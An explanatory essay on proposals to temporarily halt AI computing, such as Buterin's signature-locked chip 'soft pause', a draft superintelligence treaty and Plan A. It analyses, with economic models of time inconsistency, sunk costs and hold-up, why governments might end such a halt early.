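# Why a temporary halt of AI computing might end early, and what could hold it in place

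## Proposals to halt AI computing for a time

A temporary halt of AI computing is a proposed emergency measure in which governments would switch off most specialized AI hardware for a year or two. The halt would give researchers and institutions time to catch up with a technology that had begun to look dangerous. No government has done this. The idea grew out of milder proposals. In 2023 thousands of scientists and executives signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asking AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. Later that year Scott Alexander reviewed a debate about pausing AI in *Pause For Thought*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He reported that the organizers could find nobody willing to defend the six-month version. Most people thought the companies already needed more than six months to prepare their next big model. Chips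 would also keep improving during the pause, so progress might arrive in one jump when it ended.

By September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were making their own commitments to slow down, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Such a slowdown falls far short of switching machines off. A halt could fail because governments never agree to start it, or because they start it and then end it before anyone has made good use of the time.

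### The hardware and who depends on it

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) defines compute as the chips, data centers and electricity that an AI company runs. A company uses compute to serve customers (inference), train stronger models and do safety research. All three use the same chips, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. In Gan's model, a company going at full speed puts 50 percent of its compute into stronger models and 5 percent into safety, which leaves 45 percent for customers. Gan assumed these shares for a scenario and did not measure them.

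"Industrial" compute means thousands of machines in purpose-built data centers, as opposed to the graphics card in a home computer. The H100 is a standard AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), and work on a leading model takes thousands.

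A small number of firms own most AI computing capacity. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta hold a large part of the capacity in the United States, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are among the big owners in China. Some well-known AI developers rent much of what they use, partly from these large firms and partly from neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave that buy chips largely with borrowed money and lease them out. Banks, bond investors and private credit funds lend the money, often with the chips and the customers' rental contracts as security. Regions that host the data centers, such as northern Virginia, Texas and Ireland, get taxes, construction work and some permanent jobs. A halt would therefore reduce the owners' revenue, put repayments to lenders in doubt, and cut the host regions' tax income.

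### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed the soft pause in *d/acc* (January 2025), an essay mostly about speeding up defensive technologies. He prefers legal liability for the people who use, deploy or build AI, but would support hardware measures if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular". These measures would provide the means to reduce the world's available compute by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. He argues that having this capability would do developers little harm before then.

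Under this mechanism, manufacturers would build a small trusted chip into every new piece of industrial AI hardware. Three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, would each publish a digital signature every week. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but anyone can check it. The chip would let the hardware keep running only if all three signatures arrived, so any one body could stop the machines by withholding its signature.

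The signatures carry no machine's name. A set that keeps one data center running keeps every data center running, so there is no practical way to exempt an army's machines while everyone else's stand dark. This is Buterin's main reason for preferring a lock in the hardware to a legal order, since he expects legal orders to slide into exemptions for militaries. The rule is also lopsided in a useful way: any one of the three bodies can keep the machines off, while a restart needs all of them. (Whether the lock would hold a government that badly wanted its machines back is a separate matter.)

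The lock would go only into new chips, so the ability to halt computing would come with a delay. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. At that rate, unlocked older chips would make up a tenth of total compute about 20 months after the rule began, and a hundredth after about 40 months. The lock alone could not halt 90 percent of compute before the first date, or 99 percent before the second. Slower growth would push those dates back, and scrapping old chips would bring them forward.

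Buterin argues for the value of a pause by claiming that one year in "wartime mode" can equal a hundred years of complacent work. He offers no evidence for the ratio, and it presumes that people actually do the work. His stronger argument is that the quality of AI has depended heavily on available compute through several generations of the technology, so cutting compute by a factor of ten to a hundred could decide whether people manage to stop a runaway system. He acknowledges that the pause is a stopgap, because a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. He specifies how long the halt would last but not what would have to be true before the three bodies signed again.

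### Two longer designs

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, drafted a treaty that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until someone can build it safely. The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a training run can use. Runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, four times the limit. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict some research, because better algorithms would let smaller runs produce equally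 capable AI.

The draft agreement would restrict machines and their owners less than the soft pause, because existing AI would keep serving customers throughout, but it would last much longer. It has no end date and would end when someone judges that the danger is under control. The drafters concede that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

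Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents the plan as a year-by-year story, intended as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and declare their compute to each other. All new training then stops while existing models keep running, and after long negotiations training restarts under joint rules (*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*). Auditors sit in the data centers, and both countries raise a ceiling on AI ability at the same pace. They hold the ceiling at the level of top human experts in 2035 and go beyond it around 2040. The 2040 date is flexible, and Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that he would wait until 2100 if AI systems that people had good reason to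 trust asked for that long.

Under Plan A, the world builds more data centers, and if the deal breaks down, the parties destroy the compute they added under it. Plan A rejects a complete stop, largely on the grounds that even a well-run one would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so. Alexander points to arms control, where the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades before the last of them expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

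On that record, a halt of one or two years looks short enough to survive, but the comparison makes the soft pause look more durable than it should. A government saves money by agreeing to have fewer missiles, because missiles earn nothing. A data center stops earning money as soon as it shuts down, and its owner may still owe for the chips.

### Three measures that share a name

People use the word "pause" for measures with very different victims, and evidence about one of them often says little about another.

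The soft pause would idle machines that are already running. Because the trusted chip cannot distinguish training from inference, customers would lose service along with researchers, and nearly all revenue from the affected hardware would be lost. No government has tried this at anything like the proposed scale.

The core of the draft treaty, and the first step of Plan A, is to stop training while companies still serve customers. In Gan's model company, a ban on training stronger models would free half of the compute, which the company could then try to sell to customers. It would lose some future products but keep its income. Companies have briefly paused their own training, but they could resume whenever they chose. No government or treaty has required the whole industry to stop training.

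Governments have refused permits for new data centers before. Singapore stopped approving them in 2019 and resumed approvals selectively in 2022. Owners of existing data centers kept earning in the meantime, and may have gained from the scarcity. Permit freezes therefore show that a government can hold out for years against firms that want to build, but they are poor evidence of whether it could hold out against firms whose finished machines stand idle.

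### Why a halt might end early

The worry is that the government will end the halt while the danger that justified it is as great as before. Idle machines would cost more every month, the people who bear the cost would organize against the halt, and the government would start to fear that a rival will restart first. Everyone can foresee this outcome from the day the halt begins.

Part of the argument predates the soft pause. In the 2023 debate, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that progress in countries outside a pause sets a deadline for ending it, and that political pressure to lift it grows as those countries catch up (*Pause For Thought* lists her objections). She had in mind a pause that some countries openly refuse to join. A worldwide lock on hardware is meant to leave no such countries, or at least none with much compute, so the fear would be of secret programs instead.

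For costs to mount during a halt, owners have to keep spending money while their chips are idle. Interest, rent and security count, but the price of the chips does not, because it has already been spent. The bills also have to reach someone who cannot wait out the halt, and nobody else can be covering the losses. A company with large profits from advertising or retail might survive a year that would ruin a company that depends on renting out chips.

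The groups that lose from a policy organize best when they are few, have a lot at stake and already know the officials in question. AI companies fit that description. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology firms have used competition with China to argue against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg of Meta (then Facebook) warned the Senate about Chinese rivals while under questioning over a privacy scandal. Those campaigns opposed ordinary rules in ordinary times. Governments would presumably order a halt after some alarming event, and the companies would then face a public with its own reasons to organize. They could still use the same argument to get their machines back, citing competition with China rather than their own interest payments.

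That argument works only if the government believes, rightly or wrongly, that a rival could restart, openly or in secret, and gain a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. A government could find plenty of reasons to believe this. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) described two governments that distrust each other's motives and don't want to slow down. Buterin himself writes that slowing down is unstable in a free world, because whoever cheats the most gets ahead.

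According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret program using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, hidden chips pose little threat to a halt of one or two years. But Plan A allows legal computing to continue. After a 99 percent cut, the hidden 1.5 percent would exceed all the computing power still running legally, unless the hidden chips also had the lock.

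A government gives way only if it is able to restart AI computing and comes to care more about the pressure than the danger. Restarting because the researchers have finished, or because the risk turned out to be small, is not giving way. In practice the difference will be hard to see, because serious people already dispute the danger and will offer the government a respectable reason to end the halt. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible. He was answering Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. The campaign by those who lose from the halt and the fear of a rival are separate pressures, and either might be enough to end it. Compensating the owners would not ease the fear of China, and they would still owe interest even if inspections were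 perfect.

In the 2023 debate, by contrast, Matthew Barnett worried that a pause would never end. He pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, including the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and several bans on genetic engineering (Alexander summarizes his case). Governments clearly can keep a dangerous technology switched off, but these bans mostly prevented future activity and did not leave anybody paying for finished machines. They are stronger evidence about a freeze on permits or training than about the soft pause.

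The last claim, that everyone foresees the end, is reached by working backward from the others. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best plan on the day it is made but the planner no longer wants to carry it out when the time comes, even without learning anything unexpected. If owners expect the government to abandon the halt in this way, they will keep staff and machines ready and spend on lobbyists instead of cutting costs, while rivals prepare for the restart. This matters only if enough of them share the expectation and benefit from acting on it early. Conversely, owners who were sure that the halt would last its full term would renegotiate their loans in the first month, and the government would then face less pressure in the twelfth.

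## Time inconsistency: why a plan can be sound when made and dropped later

Economists have two standard explanations for why a planner can drop a sound plan without any bad news. The planner may be impatient, or other people may guess what the planner will do next and act accordingly. Either could end a halt of AI computing early.

### Impatience

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who draws up the best schedule for consuming a fixed stock of goods and is later free to reconsider it. Strotz concluded that the person would generally not keep to the schedule, even if his means and desires turned out exactly as he had expected.

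A person may drop a plan that was sound when made because of how he weights future dates. Champagne on September 26 may matter to Strotz because that is his birthday, and then it matters as much in March as in August. It may also matter less because September is far off, and then its weight grows as the day approaches. Weights that depend only on the calendar date give him no reason to change his plan, but weights that depend on distance usually do. The exception is a person for whom each further year of distance shrinks the weight by the same proportion, so that an outcome t years away has the weight k<sup>t</sup> for some constant k. In 1956 he compares 1957 with 1958 exactly as he will in 1957, so he has no reason to revise his plan. Strotz called this the harmony case. He supposed that most people start life with a stronger pull toward the immediate and learn to plan consistently only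 through training.

Economists often use a simple model of that pull, called present bias, in which people give full weight to the present and multiply everything later by one fixed fraction, such as 0.8. In January, a cost in June and a benefit in July are both reduced by that fraction, so their relative size doesn't change. In June, the cost gets full weight while the benefit is still multiplied by 0.8.

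According to Strotz, someone who notices that he tends to drop his plans can either bind himself in advance or give up on the ideal plan and choose the best one that he will actually carry out. Someone who does not notice keeps making plans and breaking them.

### Anticipation

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found that even a planner with no impatience can have the same problem. In one of their examples, the best outcome for society is that nobody builds on a flood plain. Once houses stand there, though, the government's best choice is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. If the government announced that it would never build levees and people believed it, they would live elsewhere. But people can predict that the government will want to protect the houses once they are built, so they build there, and army engineers then construct the levees.

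Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in each period, the government makes the choice that is best from then on, given what has already happened and that it will choose the same way later. A consistent policy is one the government will actually carry out, but it can still be a poor one. Building the levees is consistent, yet it leaves everyone worse off than if the government had been unable to build them.

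The step-by-step calculation omits the effect of tomorrow's policy on today's private decisions. In the two-period version of the model, the missing term is how much a change in tomorrow's policy would alter what people do today, multiplied by how much that matters for social welfare. If either factor is zero, choosing the best action at each moment also gives the best plan. In the flood plain neither factor is zero, but by the time the government decides about levees, people have already built there, and the government can no longer influence their choice.

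Kydland and Prescott stress that the bad result "is not due to myopia" on the planner's part. It also does not require perfect forecasts, since people only need some idea of how the government will react. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explains that the result surprised economists because it arises even in a society of identical households, without a greedy despot or conflicting goals. Kydland and Prescott's article helped earn them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

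### Rising costs are not enough

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that each month of a pause is worth 4 units and that month m costs 2 + 0.1m units. The first month costs 2.1, the tenth 3 and the twentieth 4. The government should continue as long as a month is worth at least what it costs, so the pause should last 20 months, with the last one just breaking even. The whole pause is worth 80 units and costs 61, for a gain of 19.

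The monthly cost nearly doubles during the halt, but that gives this government no reason to stop early. In month 13 the halt costs 3.3 and is worth 4, exactly as the government expected on the first day. If the cost had risen twice as fast, at 2 + 0.2m, the government would have foreseen that too, chosen a ten-month halt and completed it. In Strotz's terms, a known increase in month 13's cost depends on the calendar date, so it is the same whether the government considers it on the first day or in month 13.

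So mounting bills alone don't explain why a government would end a pause early, because a consistent planner who foresees them picks a shorter pause and sticks to it. Time inconsistency arises only if the government in month 13 weighs the same costs and benefits differently from the government in month 1, or if the owners' expectations change the costs themselves.

A pause can also end early for other reasons that look like time inconsistency from outside. If the costs rise faster than anyone forecast, the government has learned something and should revise its plan. If it announced 30 months to sound resolute, ending the pause after 20 months corrects a plan that was bad from the start. A third possibility is a race between firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms in a large enough market race toward human-level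 AI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. They race in response to one another, without anyone having to change their mind over time.

### Four routes to an early end

Present bias is the cause of time inconsistency closest to the one Strotz described. The costs of a halt arrive month by month, while the benefit (safer AI) comes later. A government with a present bias of 0.8 multiplies later benefits by 0.8, so it values the benefit from each month of the halt at 3.2 instead of 4. The example also assumes that the government cannot resume the halt after ending it.

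What happens next depends on whether the government can predict its own later decisions. A government that can't will continue the halt in month 13, when the cost is 3.3 and the benefit feels like 3.2, because it expects to complete the remaining seven months. Their gains of 2.1 feel like 1.68, which outweighs the month's loss of 0.1. In month 17, the loss is 0.5 and the remaining months feel worth only 0.24, so the government stops there, having completed 16 months.

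A government that foresees its own lapses reasons backward. It knows that it would not continue the pause through month 20, which costs 4 and feels worth 3.2. Without month 20 to follow, month 19 would have to be worthwhile on its own, and it isn't. The same reasoning applies to each month back to month 13, so this government stops after month 12. The other government does better, pausing for four months longer because it wrongly expects to keep going.

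Politicians plausibly behave like this. In *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, Harstad and Kessler (2024) model environmental policymakers who want future policies to be sustainable but are tempted to raise consumption while in office. More countries join an agreement in this model than would if preferences were consistent over time, especially where politics is unstable and polarized. A treaty is useful to a politician who distrusts future officeholders, including his later self.

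The weight a government gives to costs can also change, even if the government is not impatient. Right after an alarming event, the public is frightened and the owners of idle machines have not yet organized. A year later, the owners have hired lobbyists, found allies in the legislature and drawn attention to the people hurt by their losses. The government then gives each unit of cost more weight, even though costs are what it forecast. If that weight rises from 1 to 1.25, month 12's cost of 3.2 counts as exactly 4 and month 13's counts as 4.125, so the government ends the halt after month 12.

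A government's preferences can still shift even if it foresees the change. On day one it prefers a 20-month pause, but it knows that in month 13 it will prefer to end it. It can settle for 12 months or look for a commitment that will keep the longer pause in place. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects the owners' interests to carry more weight even before any pause, as AI companies gain economic and political power and perhaps use their own systems to influence public opinion. (He is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate.) A soft pause would at least deprive the companies of most of the machines they'd need to influence opinion this way.

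A change of government can produce the same shift at once. Strotz illustrates this with a family of brothers who live off an estate. The oldest brother decides how to divide each year's proceeds, and every year the oldest dies. Each head of the family cares about all the brothers but weighs their interests differently from his successor, so his successor will change his plan for later years. Elections create a similar problem for governments, on dates known in advance. A 20-month pause that began on a random date would include an American congressional election about five times in six.

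Elections can also lead governments to make unsound plans. Battaglini and Harstad (2020) argue in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* that incumbents seeking re-election tend to negotiate larger environmental treaties than they otherwise would, and that these may never take full effect. They report preliminary evidence consistent with this. A government might likewise announce a longer pause than it expects anyone to complete. That pause would end early, but it would have been an unsound plan for AI from the start.

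The fourth route works like the flood plain example, with chips in place of houses. An owner who is sure that machines will stay dark for 20 months has good reason to cancel orders, because chips in a warehouse earn nothing and grow old. An owner who expects a restart after about a year keeps buying, to be first in line with the newest hardware. One owner's order makes no difference, but if many owners keep buying, the industry has more idle machines, more debt and more lost revenue in every later month. Suppose this raises the monthly cost to 2 + 0.15m. Month 13 then costs 3.95 and month 14 costs 4.1, so the government ends the halt after month 13, as the owners expected. If they had all expected 20 months and cancelled their orders, the halt would have lasted 20 months.

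It is unknown how much hardware the owners would buy during a halt. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during a pause, as it did before, but the companies he describes still serve paying customers and can earn money from new chips. Under a soft pause, most new machines would earn nothing until the restart, so purchases would depend much more on when owners expected it to come.

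Here are the results side by side, with every gain measured at the weights the government had on day one:

| What happens | Last month of pause | Benefit | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government carries out the plan | 20 | 80 | 61 | 19 |
| Present bias of 0.8, lapses unforeseen | 16 | 64 | 45.6 | 18.4 |
| Present bias of 0.8, lapses foreseen | 12 | 48 | 31.8 | 16.2 |
| Weight on costs rises to 1.25, under the same government or a new one | 12 | 48 | 31.8 | 16.2 |
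| Owners keep buying chips | 13 | 52 | 39.65 | 12.35 |

Losing the last eight of the 20 months sacrifices only 2.8 of the 19 units, because the benefits of those months barely exceeded their costs. The owners' purchases do more damage, even though that pause lasts a month longer, because they also raise the cost of every earlier month. If the benefits of a pause really did accumulate evenly, its designers should worry less about the exact restart date and more about what owners do during the pause.

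### When the benefit comes only at the end

The benefits of safety research may not arrive evenly. Perhaps the pause is worth something only if researchers finish a method for controlling advanced AI, and a method that is three-fifths complete protects nobody. Suppose the whole benefit of 80 arrives at the end of month 20 and the costs are the same as before.

The government whose weight on costs has risen to 1.25 behaves differently at the end of month 12. It continues because the remaining eight months cost 29.2, which it counts as 36.5, and bring a benefit of 80. The 31.8 already spent would be wasted if it stopped, but that does not affect its decision, since continuing because of money already gone would be the sunk-cost fallacy. It would stop at that point only if its weight on costs rose above about 2.7.

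An all-or-nothing benefit therefore makes the pause easier to hold as time passes. The pause is weakest at the start, when all 61 units of cost still lie ahead and a weight of just over 1.3 would make the government abandon the plan. By the last month, the weight would have to exceed 20.

This depends on knowing when the research will be finished, which is seldom possible to predict reliably. Suppose the researchers announce at the end of month 12 that they need until month 30. The remaining 18 months cost 74.7. A government with its original weights would never have started had it known, but it should continue, because 74.7 is less than 80. A government with a weight of 1.25 puts the cost at 93.4 and stops, having gained nothing from the first year. The delay and the higher weight end the pause together, though neither would have done so alone. The government can truthfully say that it is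 responding to new information.

### When stopping early is right

Anyone who argues for holding a pause to its full term has to consider that the term may have been wrong, because a government that orders an emergency halt will know very little about how long the halt needs to last.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) gives rough numbers for a regulator who wants to cap the monthly danger from AI but does not know how productive safety research is, meaning how much protection a month of it provides. In his scenario, researchers must cut the danger of the final model by a factor of about 57. If a company puts all of its compute into safety research, this takes at least 17.2 months at the productivity he assumes. Knowledge accumulates in proportion to productivity in his equations, so if research turned out to be twice as productive, the minimum would fall to 8.6 months.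 These durations do not apply to a soft pause, which would leave far less compute for research. But a government that planned a 17-month pause and then learned that it needed only nine months should end the pause after nine.

Slow progress in safety research can also be a reason to end a halt rather than extend it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates how long to delay superintelligence if only the people alive today count, most of whom will die of ordinary causes if they have to wait too long for better medicine. Very fast progress in safety favors a short delay because the danger soon becomes small, and very slow progress usually does too because waiting achieves little. The longest delays are best when progress is in between. However, if the initial danger is extreme and safety research makes no progress at all, the best choice in his model is never to launch.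 People who give weight to future generations will mostly want longer delays than he calculates.

One can tell learning from inconsistency by asking what the original planner would do today, knowing everything the government now knows but still weighing outcomes as on day one. If that planner would also stop, the government is responding to evidence. Otherwise, the government's values have changed, and the evidence is at most an excuse. In the case of the 30-month research program, the original planner would continue.

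This test misses the flood-plain route. Once the owners have bought their extra chips, the original planner would also stop after month 13, because the costs really have risen. The mistake happened earlier, when the owners concluded that the pause would not last. In that case, an observer also has to ask whether the owners would have bought the chips if they had believed the announced date.

Observers cannot go back and ask the original planners whether new information justifies ending a pause, so they need other evidence. If the government publishes its cost forecast at the start, observers can later check whether costs exceeded it. It also helps to know whether the government would have extended the pause if the study it cites for ending it had found the opposite. Real news could favor either ending or extending a pause. So if lenders and chip buyers were already preparing for a month 12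 restart when the pause began, the finding that a minister cites in month 12 probably did not cause the restart. This evidence is suggestive at best, since those lenders may have believed from the start that the danger was exaggerated, and a single pause is only one case.

A government can make the distinction easier to draw by saying in advance which findings would end the halt. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule may direct policymakers to respond differently to different circumstances, as long as they fix the responses beforehand. A government that ends the halt because of a finding it named in advance is therefore carrying out its plan.

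It is harder to decide whose weights should count. Strotz thought that respecting a person's own choices loses its meaning here, because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals" and none of them has an obvious claim to rule the others. The same is true of governments. If a weight of 1.25 reflects skillful lobbying, the shift looks like a corruption of the plan. But it may also reflect the losses of towns that nobody consulted in the panic of the first week, losses that deserved more attention all along. A new government that won an election by promising to restart the machines has a better democratic claim than the one that switched them off.

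The case for keeping to the original plan therefore depends on why the government would drop it. It is strongest in the flood plain case, where the government's values never change and the result is worse by its own standard. It is fairly strong for present bias, because the government prefers the longer pause whenever it considers the choice well in advance. If the government's priorities have shifted or voters have replaced it, calling the early end a failure means siding with the earlier planner, which requires a separate argument.

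### Agreeing now to pause later

Many people who favor a pause would rather have it later. Katja Grace lists their reasons in *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026). They expect AI systems to be more useful for safety research if the pause starts at the last possible moment. They also think governments may have limited "pausing credit" and should not use it early. If governments pause and no disaster seems to have been averted, the public may turn against safety work altogether. Finally, they don't think present models are dangerous yet.

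For many settings of Bostrom's model, the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

Grace doubts that anyone can stop at a precise moment, because slowing down takes time. She also argues that people should not attempt the most important action in the world for the first time when everything depends on it. She thinks a pause now would make another one easier, since many people don't support a pause because they believe it is impossible. Scher and colleagues add that no one can reliably predict when AI will acquire dangerous abilities, which is a reason to set limits well short of the danger. Peter Barnett says we may recognize a point of no return only after passing it, and he expects restraint to become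 harder as the economy and the military come to depend on AI and as investors build data centers on the assumption of further progress.

Time inconsistency adds a problem that holds even if waiting is technically ideal. Suppose a government with a present bias of 0.8 is asked to approve a pause that begins in a year. All the benefits and drawbacks lie in the future, so the bias shrinks them equally and doesn't affect the comparison. The government sincerely commits to 20 months. A year later, month 1 is the present. Starting the full 20 months now feels worth 14.78 units, while starting next month feels worth 15.2. If the government doesn't see its own pattern and thinks delay is harmless, it will put off the start by a month, then do so again a month later. Strotz called this the "mañana effect". Here, the government would start on time if it could see that a month's delay would lose a little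 over half a unit. Much therefore depends on whether governments can see that waiting is dangerous, which is what Grace and her opponents disagree about.

Strotz thought people would allocate their resources sensibly among future dates as long as none of the dates was close. By that reasoning, the best time to decide how long a pause should last is well before it starts. Kydland and Prescott similarly suggested that the legislature could pass economic policy rules that take effect only after two years, which would make it nearly impossible to tailor the rules to the needs of the moment.

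But two years' notice also gives everyone else two years to react, and it is hard to predict how. Kydland and Prescott suspected that oil companies in the 1970s were holding back investment because they expected price controls. Chip owners who expected a halt might likewise build less, which would make the halt cheaper. Peter Barnett worries that governments might instead stockpile compute before a ban to keep some unmonitored capacity afterwards. Companies might also rush to finish their largest training runs before the deadline.

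A reader who commented on Grace's post thought that the best time for a pause was more than a year away, but that work on verifying one was urgent, because having the means of verification ready would help even if nobody used them yet. That seems right. Inspectors and locks would shorten the time between deciding to stop and stopping. But they would do much less to make a later government want to stop, or to make it continue for the agreed term. In the United States alone, Plan A's 2029 deal would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 to last until around 2040.

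## Sunk costs and continuing costs of idle machines

How strongly the owner of an idle data center wants to use the machines again depends on what kinds of costs they have. The biggest, the price of the chips, works differently from how people usually describe it.

### Sorting the costs

A cost is sunk if no later decision can recover it. Most of what an owner paid for chips and buildings is sunk. The owner could still sell the chips, but during a worldwide halt few people would buy them except those betting on a restart. Continuing costs, such as interest, rent, insurance and guards' wages, still come due while the machines are idle. Avoidable costs stop when the machines stop, and the clearest example is the electricity the chips would have used.

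Even electricity costs are avoidable only under some contracts. An owner who buys power by the meter saves the whole bill, and the utility loses the sale. An owner who has promised the utility a minimum payment owes that minimum whether or not the chips run. Who pays for idle rented machines also depends on the contract. The developer bears the cost if it must pay its neocloud for reserved chips even when a government has switched them off, and the neocloud bears it if the contract excuses the developer from paying.

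| Cost | Kind | Who bears it | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and buildings already bought | Sunk, apart from resale value | Shareholders, then lenders if the owner fails | Sum is fixed, resale value falls |
| Interest and rent | Continuing | Owner | Total grows each month |
| Guards, insurance, a skeleton crew | Continuing | Owner | Total grows each month |
| Minimum payments for power | Continuing | Owner | Total grows until the contract ends |
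| Metered power | Avoidable | Utility, as lost sales | Utility's loss grows each month |
| Most operating staff | Avoidable after notice | Workers, as lost wages | Workers' loss grows until they find other jobs |

Few of these bills get larger from one month to the next. Rent is the same in month ten as in month two, although an owner who borrows to pay interest will owe interest on that too. Mostly the total grows while the owner's cash runs down. Some continuing costs even become avoidable if the owner has time to act, because leases run out and a utility may accept a lower minimum. An owner who expects an early restart will pay to stay ready instead. (The government would not want the owner to save on guards, since it would struggle to keep track of thousands of unguarded chips.)

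Chips also lose value as better designs appear, whether they run or not. An idle month therefore loses much of that month's income for good, whereas it would only postpone the income if chips wore out solely through use. Depreciation is a record of money the owner has already spent, though it looks like a continuing cost because company accounts spread the purchase price over several years.

### What a restart is worth to the owner

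Suppose a campus earns $250 million a month and costs $50 million a month to run, counting only costs the owner would save by keeping it shut down. The $200 million difference is the restart surplus. Now suppose there are two such campuses, identical except that one cost $10 billion to build and the other cost $20 billion, and that the first has continuing costs of $60 million a month and the second $120 million, mainly because it carries more debt.

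| Monthly result | Built for $10 billion | Built for $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | −$60 million | −$120 million |
| Running | +$140 million | +$80 million |
| Gain from restarting | $200 million | $200 million |

Restarting the machines is worth $200 million a month to the owner. Neither the construction cost nor the continuing costs change that gain, because the owner pays them whether or not the machines run. Interest, which an owner in trouble will complain about most, affects how long the owner can hold out but not the gain from restarting.

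The construction cost did matter before anyone spent it. Spread over five years of use, and ignoring interest, $10 billion is about $167 million a month and $20 billion is about $333 million. After construction costs, the cheaper campus therefore makes about $33 million a month. The expensive one loses about $133 million a month, so its owner should never have built it. But once both campuses exist, their owners have the same reason to run them.

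So sunk capital strengthens owners' wish to restart, even if they don't commit the sunk cost fallacy. If the government forbids construction of the $10 billion campus, the company planning it loses the prospect of $33 million a month but still has the $10 billion to invest in something else. If the government switches off the finished campus, the owner loses $200 million a month, six times as much. Owners of finished machines will probably fight much harder than the firms that waited for permits in Singapore.

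Owners should also keep pressing for a restart if the market weakens. Revenue could fall by 80 percent, to $50 million a month, before an owner would do as well by leaving the machines idle. If lobbying were certain to work, an owner would gain by spending up to $200 million to bring the restart forward by a month. In practice, each owner would prefer that the others paid, because a general restart helps them all.

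The restart surplus is not enough to decide whether the government should agree, because it excludes the benefit to customers and the danger to everyone else. An owner can therefore reason correctly and still ask for something the government should refuse.

### Quasi-rents and hold-up

An older name for this kind of income is quasi-rent. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) defines an asset's quasi-rent as its value in its present use minus its salvage value, which is its value in its next best use. In the paper's example, a publisher leases a printing press for $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to operate and could earn $1,000 a day elsewhere, so its quasi-rent is $3,000 a day.

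Buying and installing the press cost the equivalent of $4,000 a day, so at $5,500 the owner just breaks even. But now that the press is in place, the publisher can claim hard times and offer less, which economists call hold-up. If a second publisher would pay $3,500 to use the press where it stands, the first can push the price down almost to that level and keep nearly $2,000 a day for itself. Without a second publisher on the site, the whole $3,000 is at risk.

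For the campus, the quasi-rent is the restart surplus minus whatever the machines could earn elsewhere. An owner in a dispute with one government can normally ship its chips to another country, which gives it some protection. A worldwide lock removes this option, so the quasi-rent comes close to the full $200 million a month. The government that controls the restart is in the publisher's position, but has no competitor. It could demand inspections, taxes or safety spending costing the owner nearly that much, and the owner would still be better off accepting than leaving the machines idle.

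It is less clear whether the halt itself counts as hold-up. Klein and colleagues reserve the term "opportunistic" for breaking a contract in a way that the other side did not anticipate. A government that responds to a real danger may have made no promise to break, and it doesn't collect the lost revenue. But investors can't verify a government's motives in advance, so they have to allow for the possibility that it will use danger as a pretext. In a footnote, Klein and colleagues call the relevance of their argument to investment in politically unstable countries "painfully obvious".

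Firms that fear hold-up avoid assets that tie them to one partner, or pay for standby facilities they would not otherwise need. AI companies might respond to the threat of a halt by renting more and owning less, or by putting up buildings that could serve another purpose. This casts some doubt on Buterin's claim that the ability to halt computing would, by itself, do developers little harm. That ability would probably make data centers more expensive to finance from the day the locks were installed. People who want AI to slow down may see the added expense as an advantage.

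Hold-up can also work in the other direction. The press owner can threaten to remove the press when the publisher has a newspaper to get out. During a halt, the government is less exposed than the publisher because it doesn't need the machines to run, but it does need the chips to stay in known places under guard. An owner close to bankruptcy could ask to be paid for keeping them there.

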